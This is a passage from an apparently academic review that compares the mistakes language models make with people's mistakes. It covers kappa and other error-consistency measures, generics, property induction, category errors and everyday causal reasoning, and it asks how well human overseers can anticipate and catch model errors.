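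If the model classifies the whale correctly but calls the dugong a fish, the tester should ask whether dugongs breathe air and suckle their young. If it gets those questions wrong, it may be guessing. If it gets them right but still answers "fish" in most wordings, it may be giving habitat more weight than those traits. A model that accepts "all whales produce milk" but rejects the statement about males shows the same pattern that Leslie and colleagues found in people, though it may have interpreted "all whales" as "all species of whale".

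Six statements about sea animals can't establish a model's pattern of errors. The tester would need many such families of statements, on unrelated topics, before calculating a measure of agreement such as kappa.

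## Measuring how alike two sets of errors are

People and a model can get the same overall score on a test while making quite different mistakes, because the score reflects only how many mistakes they made.

Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, gave 50 people and nine models ten memory tasks. One task showed them longer and longer strings of digits and scored them on the longest they could repeat. People averaged about seven digits, while every model repeated 20. The researchers wanted models that forget as people do, for instance to stand in for students, so they reminded the models that people have limited memory and make mistakes. This brought a few models' scores closer to people's.

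The study's measure of humanlikeness compares only the distributions of people's and models' scores. It is 1 minus the average amount the models' scores would have to change to match the human distribution, as a fraction of the range of possible scores. Two groups with the same distribution would get a perfect 1 even if they got different digits wrong.

The models' wrong answers were less like people's. Averaged across the models with the reminder, 87% of the wrong strings had the right length, compared with 55% of people's. These models often repeated the whole string with one or two digits changed in the middle, such as 6 7 2 6 8 8 2 7 4 9 9 for 6 7 2 6 0 8 2 7 4 9 9, which people rarely did. Making each model answer from at most four short notes generally raised the humanlikeness score further, but the strings then tended to break off early, such as 3 1 0 3 4 for 3 1 0 3 4 1 3 1, which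 is also unusual for people. After one wrong digit, people got the next one wrong 71% of the time, compared with 56% for the models with the reminder and 94% for those with notes.

To find differences like these, the tester has to compare answers question by question. Three measures do this, and each tests a different level of resemblance.

| Measure | What it compares | What a high value shows |
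|---|---|---|
| Correlation of difficulty | How often people and the model miss each question, or each kind of question | The same questions, or kinds of question, are hard for both |
| Error consistency (kappa) | Whether each is right or wrong on each question | Both miss the same questions |
| Rate of identical wrong answers | Which wrong answers they give when both are wrong | Both give the same wrong answers |

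None of the three can establish that people and the model err for the same reason.

### Correlation of difficulty

With many answers to each question, a tester can calculate how often people miss it and how often the model does. The correlation between these two sets of rates ranges from −1 to 1. It is close to 1 if the questions people miss most are also those the model misses most, and close to 0 if the two rates are unrelated.

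Correlation does not depend on the total number of errors. Among the Korean pupils of 2012, 45% misclassified the salamander, 40% the turtle and 9% the whale. A model that made each mistake a tenth as often, on 4.5%, 4% and 0.9% of its tries, would have a correlation of almost exactly 1 with the pupils. Correlation is therefore useful for comparing people with a much more accurate model, as long as the model errs often enough for its error rates to differ from question to question.

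The result also depends on how coarsely the tester groups the questions. Studdiford and Lupyan's figure of 0.89, for example, compares kinds of scenario. *HUME* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 between human and model performance across 19 combinations of text task and language. For single questions, *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) reports little or no positive correlation on most of its datasets. Its measures of human difficulty may be part of the reason. They include experts' ratings, question length and the number of reasoning steps, and people don't always miss the questions that experts call hard.

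A strong model can succeed where people fail, even if models and people tend to find the same problems hard. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a test of language models on Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on the puzzles that more people solved. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles for which all three human answers were wrong, so an overseer who expected it to fail on those puzzles would usually have been mistaken.

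### Error consistency

Geirhos and colleagues introduced error consistency in 2020 to compare how people and machine vision systems recognise objects. They adapted Cohen's kappa, a 1960 formula for measuring how well two raters agree. The tester marks every answer right or wrong, then counts the questions that both answerers got right or both got wrong.

Two accurate answerers will agree on most questions even if their errors are unrelated, because both are usually right. Kappa corrects for this:

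kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two answerers get proportions p1 and p2 of the questions right, expected agreement is p1·p2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2). The first term is the chance that both are right and the second is the chance that both are wrong, assuming their errors are unrelated. Kappa is 1 if they are right and wrong on exactly the same questions, 0 if they agree as often as expected, and negative if they agree less often than that.

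Suppose a tester asks 100 yes/no questions about categories. The majority human answer is right on 80 of them, and a model is right on 90. Expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Kappa then depends on how many of the model's 10 errors are on questions that people also miss.

| Questions both get wrong | Questions both get right | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
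| 5 | 75 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 72 | 0.74 | 0 |
| 0 | 70 | 0.70 | −0.15 |

In the top row, kappa is (0.90 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.62. Kappa is 0 when there are two shared errors, because people miss a fifth of the questions and a model with unrelated errors would make about a fifth of its errors on those questions by chance.

Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee a high kappa. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) describes a test in which people and the model Gemini 3 Pro used the same tool to search a large collection of documents. Both answered about 82% of the questions correctly, but kappa was only 0.24. People correctly answered 54 questions that the model got wrong, and the model correctly answered 53 that people got wrong. These counts are close because the two were about equally accurate, and kappa is low because the counts add up to 107 disagreements.

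*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) explains kappa in terms of copying. Two equally accurate answerers would have a kappa of 0.24 if one copied 24% of its results from the other and was right or wrong independently on the rest.

A kappa above 0 still doesn't show that people and the model share a mistaken idea. The formula treats all questions as equally hard, so if both do worse on obscure animals, their errors will overlap more than expected. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) dealt with a similar problem when comparing models with people on questions about images. Each person could look at some images for as long as they liked but saw others for only 80 milliseconds. The researchers shuffled each model's right answers among questions that people found about equally hard, which kept the model's accuracy but removed any finer resemblance.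 For nine of the 14 tested models that pass the image and the question to a language model together, the real errors leaned further towards the ones people made without a time limit than the shuffled errors did, so difficulty alone can't explain the match in those nine.

### Why unequal accuracies cap kappa

In the 100-question example, kappa could not have been higher than 0.62. People made 20 errors and the model made 10, so people missed at least 10 questions that the model got right. Observed agreement could therefore be no higher than 0.90. Kappa can reach 1 only if people and the model make the same number of errors.

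The cap gets much lower as models improve. If the model got 98 of the 100 questions right, its kappa with people would be at most 0.15, even if people also made both of its errors. Klein and colleagues prove that a perfect model has a kappa of 0 with anyone who makes mistakes. Between two perfect answerers, kappa is undefined because the formula divides by zero. Someone comparing 0.15 with 0.62 might conclude that the 98% model makes less humanlike errors than the 90% model, even though people share every error that either model makes.

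To limit this problem, Klein and colleagues recommend questions that the answerers get right about 75% of the time, and no more than 90%. That's hard with commonsense questions, since the best models in Kelly and colleagues' study got 96% to 98% right. A tester can search for questions that a model fails, but its errors on those questions may not be typical of the ones it makes in ordinary use. For a very accurate model, listing its few errors and reporting how many of them people also make is probably more informative.

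Estimating kappa precisely also requires many questions. Klein and colleagues simulated pairs of answerers with a true kappa of 0.5 and found that, even with 400 questions, the 95% confidence interval was about 0.2 wide. With 100 questions it would be roughly twice as wide, so the 0.62 in the example would be a very rough estimate. They suggest using at least 1,000 questions, and they estimate the interval by bootstrapping, which means randomly drawing as many questions as the test contains, with repeats allowed, and recalculating kappa. Doing this thousands of times shows how much kappa could vary.

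If the test consists of families of related statements, like the six about sea animals, the tester should draw whole families. A model that calls a dugong a fish in one wording will probably do so in others, so four wordings provide less evidence than four unrelated questions.

Klein and colleagues also applied bootstrapping to an earlier comparison of people with 52 vision models. People still agreed with one another more than with the models, but every model's interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking. A small difference in kappa between two models is therefore weak evidence that one model's errors are more humanlike than the other's.

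### Identical wrong answers

If people call a whale a fish and a model calls it a reptile, both are wrong, so kappa counts the question as agreement. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out that this overestimates similarity. Suppose each of the 100 questions had four options, and people also missed all ten questions that the model missed. Kappa would be 0.62 whether the model always or never chose people's wrong answer.

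The tester can separate these cases by counting how often the wrong answers match on questions that both get wrong. With three wrong options, a model that chose among them at random would match about a third of the time.

*Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* uses a version of this measure. When ten models from the Qwen and Llama families chose a letter from A to D and got the question wrong, they picked the students' most common wrong answer 49% to 59% of the time. The range was 39% to 44% when the researchers instead used the probability each model assigned to each option's full text. Both ranges are above the one third expected from choosing at random among the three wrong options, but a tester who used only one scoring method could overstate or understate the resemblance.

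Goel and colleagues propose one measure that combines the last two comparisons. They designed it for errors that two models share, but it could also compare a model with people. It counts agreement only when both choose the same option, and it can use the probability a model assigns to each option. If the tester uses only the chosen answers and each question has two options, the measure equals kappa.

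### Shares and numbers

Researchers often report humanlike errors as a share of all the errors a model makes, which can be misleading when models differ in accuracy. Suppose an older model makes 40 errors on a test, 12 of them humanlike, and a newer one makes 10 errors, 5 of them humanlike. The humanlike share is higher for the newer model (50% versus 30%), even though it makes fewer than half as many humanlike errors.

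On the student questions, the smallest Qwen model made 1,781 errors and chose the students' most common wrong answer in 51.6% of them, or about 919. The largest made 435 errors and chose that answer in 59.3% of them, or about 258. A slightly larger share of the largest model's errors match the students', but it makes less than a third as many matching errors.

An overseer can use the number of humanlike errors to estimate how many mistakes will get past them, and the share of errors that are humanlike to judge how much their checking helps. In the invented example, an overseer who catches every alien error and misses every humanlike one would miss 12 wrong answers from the older model and only 5 from the newer one. The newer model is therefore safer to rely on, even though the overseer would catch only half of its errors, compared with 70% of the older model's.

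Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, gave 38 models 383 logic problems for which a theory of human reasoning predicts a particular wrong conclusion. When models had higher scores on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, a larger share of their errors tended to match the theory's predictions (correlation 0.36). But the share of all problems on which models made these errors showed no significant trend with score. The study is therefore some evidence that the mix of errors changes as models improve, but not that better models make humanlike errors more often. It had no human participants, so "humanlike" here means only that an error matches the theory's prediction.

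### How well people agree with one another

We can't expect a model to match people much better than people match one another, so a kappa between a model and people is hard to interpret without one between people. In one experiment that Geirhos and colleagues analysed, ten people identified objects in 1,280 images in which each object had the surface texture of a different one. Kappa between two people averaged only 0.33, and kappa between people and ResNet-50, a standard vision model of the time, was much lower, at 0.07. On a different set of images, *LAION-C* (2025) reports values of 0.15 to 0.45 for more recent models.

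The ceiling changes with the conditions of the test. In the study by Kang and colleagues, kappa between one person and the majority of the others averaged 0.63 when participants read the question first and then looked at the image for as long as they liked, but 0.37 when they saw the image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question. The closest matches between a model and a group of people reached about 0.4, well below 0.63 but slightly above 0.37. A tester who took the ceiling from the 80-millisecond condition but compared models with people's unhurried answers would therefore wrongly conclude that the best models had reached it.

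Some researchers divide a model's kappa with people by the kappa between people, to show how close the model is to the human ceiling. Brain-Score, which ranks vision models by their resemblance to the brain, does this. But people tend to be about equally accurate, so differences in accuracy hardly limit the kappa between them. A far more accurate model might be unable to reach that kappa even if people also made every error it made.

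The result also depends on whether the tester compares the model with individuals or with a group. Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudowords as probes*, reanalysed an experiment in which 60 Italian speakers chose which of two invented words was closer in meaning to a real one. There were no right answers, so the comparison measured only whether models made the same choices as people. When the researchers split the participants into random halves, the two halves' choices had a typical correlation of 0.85, so the group's preferences were stable. Individuals disagreed much more, often splitting about 70 to 30. Even a model that always made the majority's choice would therefore match individuals no more than about 70% of the time. FastText, an older program that represents words by the strings of letters in them, came close to that limit, matching individuals 66% of the time. None of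 the five language models exceeded 59%.

The same reasoning applies to identical wrong answers. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* gives the example of a question on which 30% of students choose one wrong option, 20% another and 15% the third. Of the students who get it wrong, 46% choose the most common wrong answer. If a model chose that answer in 59% of its errors on questions like this, it would make the typical student mistake more reliably than students do.

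People don't fully agree with themselves either. When participants in Studdiford and Lupyan's study saw the everyday scenarios a second time, their accuracy on the two occasions correlated at 0.60. In 15 of the 22 combinations of scenario type and question format, Gemma-4-12b matched individual participants as well as the participants matched themselves. For those 15, the test can't show whether a closer match to individuals is possible, because the remaining differences are no larger than those between one person's first and second answers.

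## Model errors about categories and kinds

People readily accept "lions have manes" but not "lions are male", although more lions are male than have manes. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (Abassy, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether twelve language models judge generics like these on the same grounds as people. Neither judgement about lions is a commonsense error, but people's mistakes about "all" statements seem to start from generics that sound true, so a model that accepted different generics would probably make different mistakes.

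### Why some generics sound true

Prevalence is how common a property is within a kind. Being male is more prevalent among lions than having a mane, since male cubs have no manes. Cue validity is how strongly a property indicates the kind. An animal with a mane may well be a lion, but a male animal could belong to almost any species.

Ryu and colleagues had measured both in people in 2022. Participants rated prevalence (P) from 0 to 100 and cue validity (C) from −3 to +3, and a separate group rated how acceptable each generic was, also from −3 to +3. For 64 generics that give a kind some property, the average ratings fitted this formula:

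acceptability = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01PC

Because of the last term, cue validity matters most for rare properties. When prevalence is 10, raising cue validity from −1 to 2 moves the predicted rating from −2.5 (clear rejection) to 0.7 (mild acceptance). When prevalence is 90, the same change moves it only from 1.5 to 2.3. So people can accept "mosquitoes carry malaria" even though very few mosquitoes do.

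Abassy and colleagues asked the models for the same three ratings of Ryu's statements and of 732 generics from web pages and Reddit. They estimated the last term of the formula in four ways for each model, which gave 48 estimates. The term is negative for people, and it was negative in 43 of these estimates. Only 14 of the negative estimates were statistically significant, but none of the positive ones were. The models therefore seem to combine prevalence and cue validity roughly as people do, though the pattern is weaker in the models.

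On the 64 statements, each model's acceptability ratings correlated with people's average ratings at between 0.47 and 0.83. Gemma-2-9B, a small model from 2024, matched people most closely. The two newest models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash, had correlations of only 0.68 and 0.58, so there is no sign here that models' judgements of generics become more humanlike as models improve.

Prevalence and cue validity account for 55% of the variation in people's ratings and 3% to 42% of the variation in models' ratings, depending on the model. The researchers therefore tried other factors, including whether a property is characteristic of the kind or merely common. For example, most Canadians are right-handed, but people reject "Canadians are right-handed", and so do most of the larger models. Nearly all the models also rated right-handedness as uncharacteristic of Canadians.

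Some psychologists have argued that people need little evidence to accept a generic about a striking, dangerous property, such as carrying malaria. The models correctly identified the striking properties but gave them almost no weight. People may mostly ignore how striking a property is too. Abassy and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hermans and colleagues in which danger affected people's judgements only when a property was neither rare nor common.

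In almost every model, the factor with the most weight was whether the model rated the statement as factually accurate. The models still rejected up to a quarter of the statements they rated accurate, so rating a statement accurate isn't the same as finding it acceptable. The researchers also altered the internal activity associated with factual accuracy in six small models. Giving low-rated statements the activity typical of high-rated ones raised their acceptability by up to 1.8 points in five of the models, which suggests that the models use this information. Nobody seems to have collected matching accuracy ratings from people, so we don't know whether people rely less on factual accuracy.

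Models differed from people more clearly on some individual statements. People were nearly neutral about "lions are male", while almost every model rejected it. Five of the six small models rejected "knives cut people", although all six rated it as accurate. Abassy and colleagues suspect that safety training had made them less likely to agree with blunt statements about harm. Almost every model accepted "tables are 10 feet long", perhaps because they were judging the grammar, although half of them rated it as inaccurate. An overseer who knew only how people judge generics would have struggled to predict the answers about knives and tables.

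### From "lions have manes" to "all lions have manes"

It is an error to accept a false statement like "all lions have manes" because the generic "lions have manes" sounds true. Researchers have looked for this error in language models since at least 2022. In *Generic Overgeneralization in Pre-trained Language Models*, Ralethe and Buys (2022) gave BERT and RoBERTa, a similar early model, sentences with a blank at the start, such as "___ lions have manes". BERT ranked "all" first, followed by "most" and "some". RoBERTa ranked "some" first and "all" third.

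Ralethe and Buys then trained the models further on facts about animals, including differences between the sexes. BERT's top choices became "mountain", "young" and "male", and RoBERTa's became "male", "mountain" and "sea". Choosing "male" produces a true sentence, "Male lions have manes". Across the whole test, words such as "all" and "most" fell far in the models' rankings but didn't disappear.

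The scoring counted "some", "few" and "many" as signs of overgeneralisation along with "all". *Exceptions, Instantiations, and Overgeneralization* (Allaway, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2024) points out that "some ducks lay eggs" is true, so a model that prefers it hasn't overgeneralised. Filling in a blank also shows only which word is likely to come before "lions", not whether the model would accept the resulting sentence.

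Allaway and colleagues, including the philosopher who led the original work on "all ducks lay eggs", counted only genuine "all" statements. They also generated about 370,000 examples and exceptions for some 17,000 generics to test whether mentioning an exception would correct the error. The language models they tested overgeneralised and, as with people, mentioning exceptions didn't entirely stop them.

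*Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?* (Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues, 2024) found a weaker hint of the same tendency using generics from ordinary writing, such as "yellow potatoes have white flowers". The researchers put "all", "most" and "some" in front of each generic and recorded which word made the rest of the sentence most predictable to three Mistral models. "All" and "most" each did so about 40% of the time. The high figure for "all" might reflect overgeneralisation, but some generics, such as "beetles are insects", are true of every member, and the researchers hadn't separated these out.

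When Abassy and colleagues repeated the exercise on six small models, "all" ranked first most often for every model. In nearly every case, though, "all" tended to rank first for the most prevalent properties and "some" for the least prevalent. A model that tracks frequency reasonably well should show this pattern, so these results are poor evidence of a humanlike error.

The models' ratings are more useful for guessing which "all" statements a model would get wrong. People often overgeneralise "ducks lay eggs" to "all ducks lay eggs", but they seldom do the same with "cars have radios", apparently because laying eggs seems part of what a duck is. Seven of the twelve models rated traits like laying eggs as more characteristic than traits like having radios, even after the researchers allowed for prevalence. For the other five, the difference was not significant. If current models do accept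 false "all" statements, some may accept the same ones as people, while others may accept different ones.

People may make this error partly because they overestimate how common the trait is. For twelve generics like "ducks lay eggs", they put the chance that a member of the kind has the property at 69% on average, although such traits usually belong to only one sex. The models' prevalence ratings correlated with people's across the 64 statements, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.85, but a correlation can't show whether the models also overestimate. None of this work measures how often a 2026 model agrees that all lions have manes, though that could be tested in an afternoon.

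### Drawing conclusions from generics

People also use generics as premises. Someone who knows that birds fly, and hears that Tweety is a bird, can reasonably conclude that Tweety flies, then take it back on learning that Tweety is a penguin. Philosophers call this default reasoning. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025) tested 28 models, all from 2024 or earlier, on 20 patterns of default reasoning. On the 15 patterns that experts consider uncontroversial, Claude 3 Opus got 97% right and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 96%, compared with 50% for guessing.

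The models did much worse when they had to say whether a conclusion was certain. "Cats are cute" and "Chuck is a cat" make it reasonable to infer that Chuck is cute, but the conclusion doesn't follow deductively, because Chuck could be an exception. The table shows the average accuracy of the 28 models on three versions of this pattern.

| First premise | Question about the conclusion | Right answer | Average accuracy |
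|---|---|---|---|
| Cats are cute | Can we reasonably infer it? | Yes | About 80% |
| Cats are cute | Does it follow deductively? | No | 25% |
| All cats are cute | Does it follow deductively? | Yes | 75% |

The models answered "yes" at least about three quarters of the time in every row. They may have treated "cats are cute" as "all cats are cute", or failed to account for the word "deductively". Kirkpatrick and Sterken also allow that some models may simply have been biased toward answering "yes".

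If the first explanation is right, these models treat generics as "all" statements. People make the opposite error when they agree that all ducks lay eggs, because they treat an "all" statement as a generic. A model summarising a company handbook might read "contractors invoice monthly" and report that a particular contractor must have sent an invoice in May. An overseer looking for false "all" statements would miss this error because the word "all" never appears.

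It is premature to call this error alien, because Kirkpatrick and Sterken scored the models against expert judgements and tested no human participants. Many people would probably also say that Chuck's cuteness follows. Kirkpatrick and Sterken note that people often resist some inferences that experts endorse, particularly about individuals already known to be exceptional in another way.

Asking the models to write out their reasoning often made them less accurate. Among those that had scored above 75% without it, accuracy fell by 11 percentage points on average, although both versions of GPT-4o improved. When Kirkpatrick and Sterken read a sample of the failures, they found models treating exceptions as counterexamples, as if one penguin disproved "birds fly". The explanations Abassy and colleagues collected from their small models show something similar. They were much more likely to contain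 words such as "all", "generalization" and "implies all" when the model went on to reject a generic.

A model that reads a generic like "birds fly" as "all birds fly" can make two different mistakes. It may conclude too confidently that a particular bird flies, or it may reject the generic because of exceptions such as penguins. The second mistake is probably easier to catch, since most people know that penguins don't disprove the generic.

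Models can also make errors when given new information. Allaway and colleagues (2024) found that models drew sensible conclusions from generics but were less consistent about revising those conclusions when given an exception. Leidinger and colleagues (2024) found that models changed their answers even when the added example was irrelevant or supported the generic. Peters and colleagues (2026) found that models rated generics about scientific findings as more credible and more widely applicable than people did. An overseer who reads a generic in a model's summary of a study may therefore take it as a weaker claim than the model's ratings would suggest.

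### From cats to lions

Someone who learns that cats have sesamoid bones would probably guess that lions have them too, and be less sure about giraffes. Psychologists call this property induction, and they study it with unfamiliar or unnamed properties so that people have to rely on what they know about the categories. Property induction is useful for oversight because it concerns what a model will conclude about things nobody has told it.

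*Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models* (Han, Ransom and colleagues, 2023) compared people with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven patterns from a 1990 study by Osherson and colleagues. In each trial, participants chose the stronger of two arguments. The final data came from 110 people and covered 792 pairs of arguments about mammals, birds and vehicles.

The table shows in how many of these three domains people and each model significantly preferred the argument that the 1990 study would predict. "Reversed" means they significantly preferred the other argument.

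| Pattern | Predicted to be stronger | Predicted to be weaker | People | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Robins and blue jays, so sparrows | Robins and blue jays, so geese | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Typicality | Robins, so all birds | Penguins, so all birds | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Specificity | Blue jays and falcons, so all birds | Blue jays and falcons, so all animals | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| More examples, general conclusion | Sparrows, eagles and hawks, so all birds | Sparrows and eagles, so all birds | 3 | 3 | 2 |
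| More examples, specific conclusion | Pigs, wolves and foxes, so gorillas | Pigs and wolves, so gorillas | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Diversity, general conclusion | Hippos and hamsters, so all mammals | Hippos and rhinos, so all mammals | 0 (1 reversed) | 2 | 0 |
| Diversity, specific conclusion | Lions and giraffes, so rabbits | Lions and tigers, so rabbits | 0 (1 reversed) | 0 | 0 |
| Outside example, general conclusion | Crows and peacocks, so all birds | Crows, peacocks and rabbits, so all birds | 3 | 2 | 0 (1 reversed) |
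| Outside example, specific conclusion | Flies, so bees | Flies and orangutans, so bees | 2 | 0 (3 reversed) | 0 |
| Asymmetry | Mice, so bats | Bats, so mice | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Inclusion fallacy | Robins, so all birds | Robins, so ostriches | 1 | 0 (1 reversed) | 0 |

GPT-4 reproduced the patterns that people showed most reliably, except where the extra example came from outside the group. People thought that an argument from flies to a conclusion about bees became weaker when orangutans were added as a second example. One explanation is that they assume whoever supplied the facts was trying to be helpful and so wouldn't bring up orangutans to make a point about insects. GPT-4 strongly preferred the argument with the orangutans, often explaining that more examples make a conclusion stronger.

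GPT-3.5 reproduced almost none of the human patterns, but much of its failure came from the format, because it often reacted to the order of the two arguments. When Han and colleagues presented each pair in both orders in earlier work, GPT-3.5 seemed to show the similarity, typicality and specificity patterns.

The GPT-4 figures also need careful interpretation. Han and colleagues tried several prompts and reported the one that performed best, which probably makes GPT-4 look slightly more humanlike than it was. But people gave about 220 answers for each pattern in each domain and GPT-4 gave 24, so its preferences had to be stronger to reach statistical significance.

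Only the inclusion fallacy is an outright error. If all birds have a property, then ostriches have it, so the argument from robins to all birds can't be stronger than the argument from robins to ostriches. GPT-4 never showed the fallacy to a significant degree, and with birds it significantly preferred the logically safer argument. People showed the fallacy only with vehicles. The study is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 generalised much as people do, but little evidence about whether it makes the same mistakes.

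In a second experiment, 610 people rated how likely a single conclusion was, given one or two facts. When the conclusion was about another specific animal or vehicle, GPT-4's ratings tracked people's nearly as well as a formula psychologists had designed for this task. When the facts concerned one mammal and the conclusion was about all mammals, GPT-4's ratings did not correlate with people's. GPT-3.5 did better on general conclusions. Han and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's post-training, which discouraged unsupported claims, may have kept it from generalising from one animal.

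Both models are long out of date, so the table is a poor guide to what a 2026 model would do. But the two datasets are public, so anyone could test a newer model on the same arguments.

### Whether a model's concepts stay the same

BERT classified a whale differently depending on whether the prompt was singular or plural. Models can also be inconsistent when the task changes. Suppose a tester asks a model to rate how alike a turtle and a frog are, then to list the features of each. The model's two sets of answers might not reflect the same underlying idea of turtles and frogs, whereas a person's probably would.

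*Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), by Siddharth Suresh and colleagues, used three standard methods from psychology to map how people and several models organise concepts of tools, reptiles and amphibians. People's maps were much the same across methods, languages and cultures. Individually, the models' maps were fairly close to the human ones, but a model's maps from different tasks agreed with one another less than people's did.

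A tester who used only one of these methods could therefore have concluded that a model organised animals as people do, and been wrong about how it would behave in the next task. Similarly, an overseer who sees that a model sorts products into departments well, for example, has only weak evidence about how it will describe those products. The models date from 2023 or earlier, and it is unclear whether newer ones are more stable.

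In *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025) asked 365 Italian speakers to list examples of 187 everyday categories, such as dog, pasta and fir tree. They gave eight open models the same task, also in Italian. The five examples people produced most readily overlapped by only 10% to 24% with the five each model produced most readily.

Many of the mismatches are harmless. For dogs, people most readily named labradors, German shepherds, dachshunds, chihuahuas and golden retrievers. Mistral's Nemo-12B, the model with the highest overlap, gave three of these along with beagles and huskies, which are also reasonable answers. The researchers also matched exact wording, so they counted the singular and plural of a word as different answers. It's hard to say how low 24% is without knowing how well one group of Italians would match another.

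Other answers were errors, and strange ones. Some models offered the calf as a kind of leg. They also took the form of a real name and extended it, producing a "white Scotch fir" and a candelabrum with 13 arms. Pedrotti and colleagues counted an answer as valid if it appeared at least once in a huge collection of Italian web pages. By that standard, 82% of the answers from Llama-3.1-70B were valid, but only 53% of those from Mistral-7B. (The true figures may be a little higher. One answer they call biologically implausible is a geranium with oak leaves, which gardeners do grow.)

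Someone who doesn't know much about fir trees would have trouble recognizing "white Scotch fir" as an error, because it sounds like the name of a real tree. An overseer who doesn't know the subject and finds the name plausible can miss the error without sharing any false belief.

Pedrotti and colleagues tested no GPT models because they needed access to each model's internal probabilities, and the largest model they tested had 70 billion parameters. Better models would presumably make up fewer kinds of tree. It is less certain whether they would also name the same dog breeds as people do, since training for accuracy would not correct a model for naming a beagle first.

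### The animals people misclassify

The most direct test of humanlike category errors would be to ask a current model the questions about the salamander, the turtle and the penguin, and compare its wrong answers with people's. A brief search found no study that did this with models from 2025 or 2026, though one may exist.

*Evaluating Large Language Models for IUCN Red List Species Information* (2025) offers indirect evidence on whether models make humanlike category errors. It tests models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 on species from the main international list of extinction risks. The models averaged 94.9% on scientific classification, scoring 98% when the wrong options were random and 92% when they were biologically related to the right one. The test had no human participants, and its wrong options came from the scientific family tree. Many people think turtles are amphibians because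 of where they live, so options chosen by ancestry are a poor test of whether a model makes the same mistake.

Abassy and colleagues had human ratings for 20 statements that place one category inside another, such as "dogs are mammals" and the reverse, "mammals are dogs". People and models rated how likely a member of the first category was to belong to the second, and the models' average ratings had a correlation of 0.98 with people's. But people rarely get these statements wrong, so the agreement shows only that people and models know the same easy facts.

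A current model would probably classify most famous animals correctly. At an error rate of a few per cent, a tester would need hundreds of less familiar species to collect enough mistakes to compare with people's, and many of those people wouldn't know the species. The most useful animals to include are the few that people know well but still misclassify, such as turtles.

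## Model errors in everyday reasoning

People can know every fact they need and still draw the wrong conclusion. Everyone knows that soup on a table doesn't get warmer because somebody has turned on a stove, but people often answer a question about this incorrectly. Several studies have compared reasoning errors like this one with those of language models. Some examine the wrong answers themselves, which the work on categories rarely does.

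### Believable conclusions

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. Validity doesn't depend on whether the conclusion is believable, but people's judgments of validity often do. Many people accept that if all students read, and some people who read also write essays, then some students must write essays. Far fewer accept the argument when "write essays" becomes "are professors". Both versions are invalid, because the readers who write essays or are professors might not include any students. Psychologists call this influence of believability a content effect. In a 1983 experiment by Evans and colleagues, participants accepted invalid arguments about 90% of the time when the conclusion was believable.

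Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, tested people and models of the time, including GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, on new arguments of this kind. People and all the models were more accurate when the believable answer was also the logical one. On much simpler problems, such as what follows if puddles are bigger than seas, people and models were usually right, and content did not clearly affect their accuracy.

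The models resembled people less on the Wason selection task, a classic logic puzzle. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. Testing the rule requires turning over the D and the 7, but people tend to choose the D and the 3, which the rule mentions. People and models both did better when the rule described a realistic situation. But the models were generally more accurate than people, and their errors more often involved an irrelevant card like the F. With a different scoring method, some models' errors looked more human. So changes in content could affect the accuracy of people and models in the same way without leading them to the same wrong answers.

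Content effects have persisted in later models. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) describes later work that found them in a wider range of logical inferences. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a competition that lowers a system's score if believability affects its judgements of validity.

### Soup on the table, stew on the table

Studdiford and Lupyan asked about everyday cause and effect because people rarely judge formal arguments in daily life. They wrote 433 short scenarios in 11 categories, with questions such as whether a glass breaks or where a painting is after someone turns around. People chose the right answer 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

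Small changes to a scenario had large effects on the answers. Both people and models correctly said that soup on the stove gets warmer when Ali turns the stove on, but both often said that soup on the table would get warmer too. Yet when people were told that the soup got colder and asked where it had been, they usually answered correctly that it had been on the table. Changing the food also changed the answers, as 79% of people said that coffee on the table would get colder, but fewer than 1% said so of stew.

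Some of these answers may not be mistakes. A storyteller who mentions a stove usually implies somebody is about to cook, and stew suggests cooking more strongly than coffee does. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that the scenarios are somewhat ambiguous, so they asked only which of two endings was more likely.

They also checked whether people were being careless. A second group saw questions again later in the session, and if someone had missed a question the first time, the odds that they would miss it again were 3.8 times as high. People also wrote justifications for their wrong answers. These results make carelessness an unlikely explanation for most of the errors, but they don't rule out that people read the story differently, since someone who imagines Ali cooking the stew the first time will probably do so again.

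Gemma-4-12b, whose answers had the 0.89 correlation with human accuracy across scenario types, got only 61% right. The larger Gemma-4-31b was about as accurate as people. DeepSeek-R1 got 90% and GPT-5.2 got 87%, and both matched the human pattern less well, largely because they avoided mistakes that people often made. An overseer who expected GPT-5.2 to fail wherever people fail would raise many false alarms.

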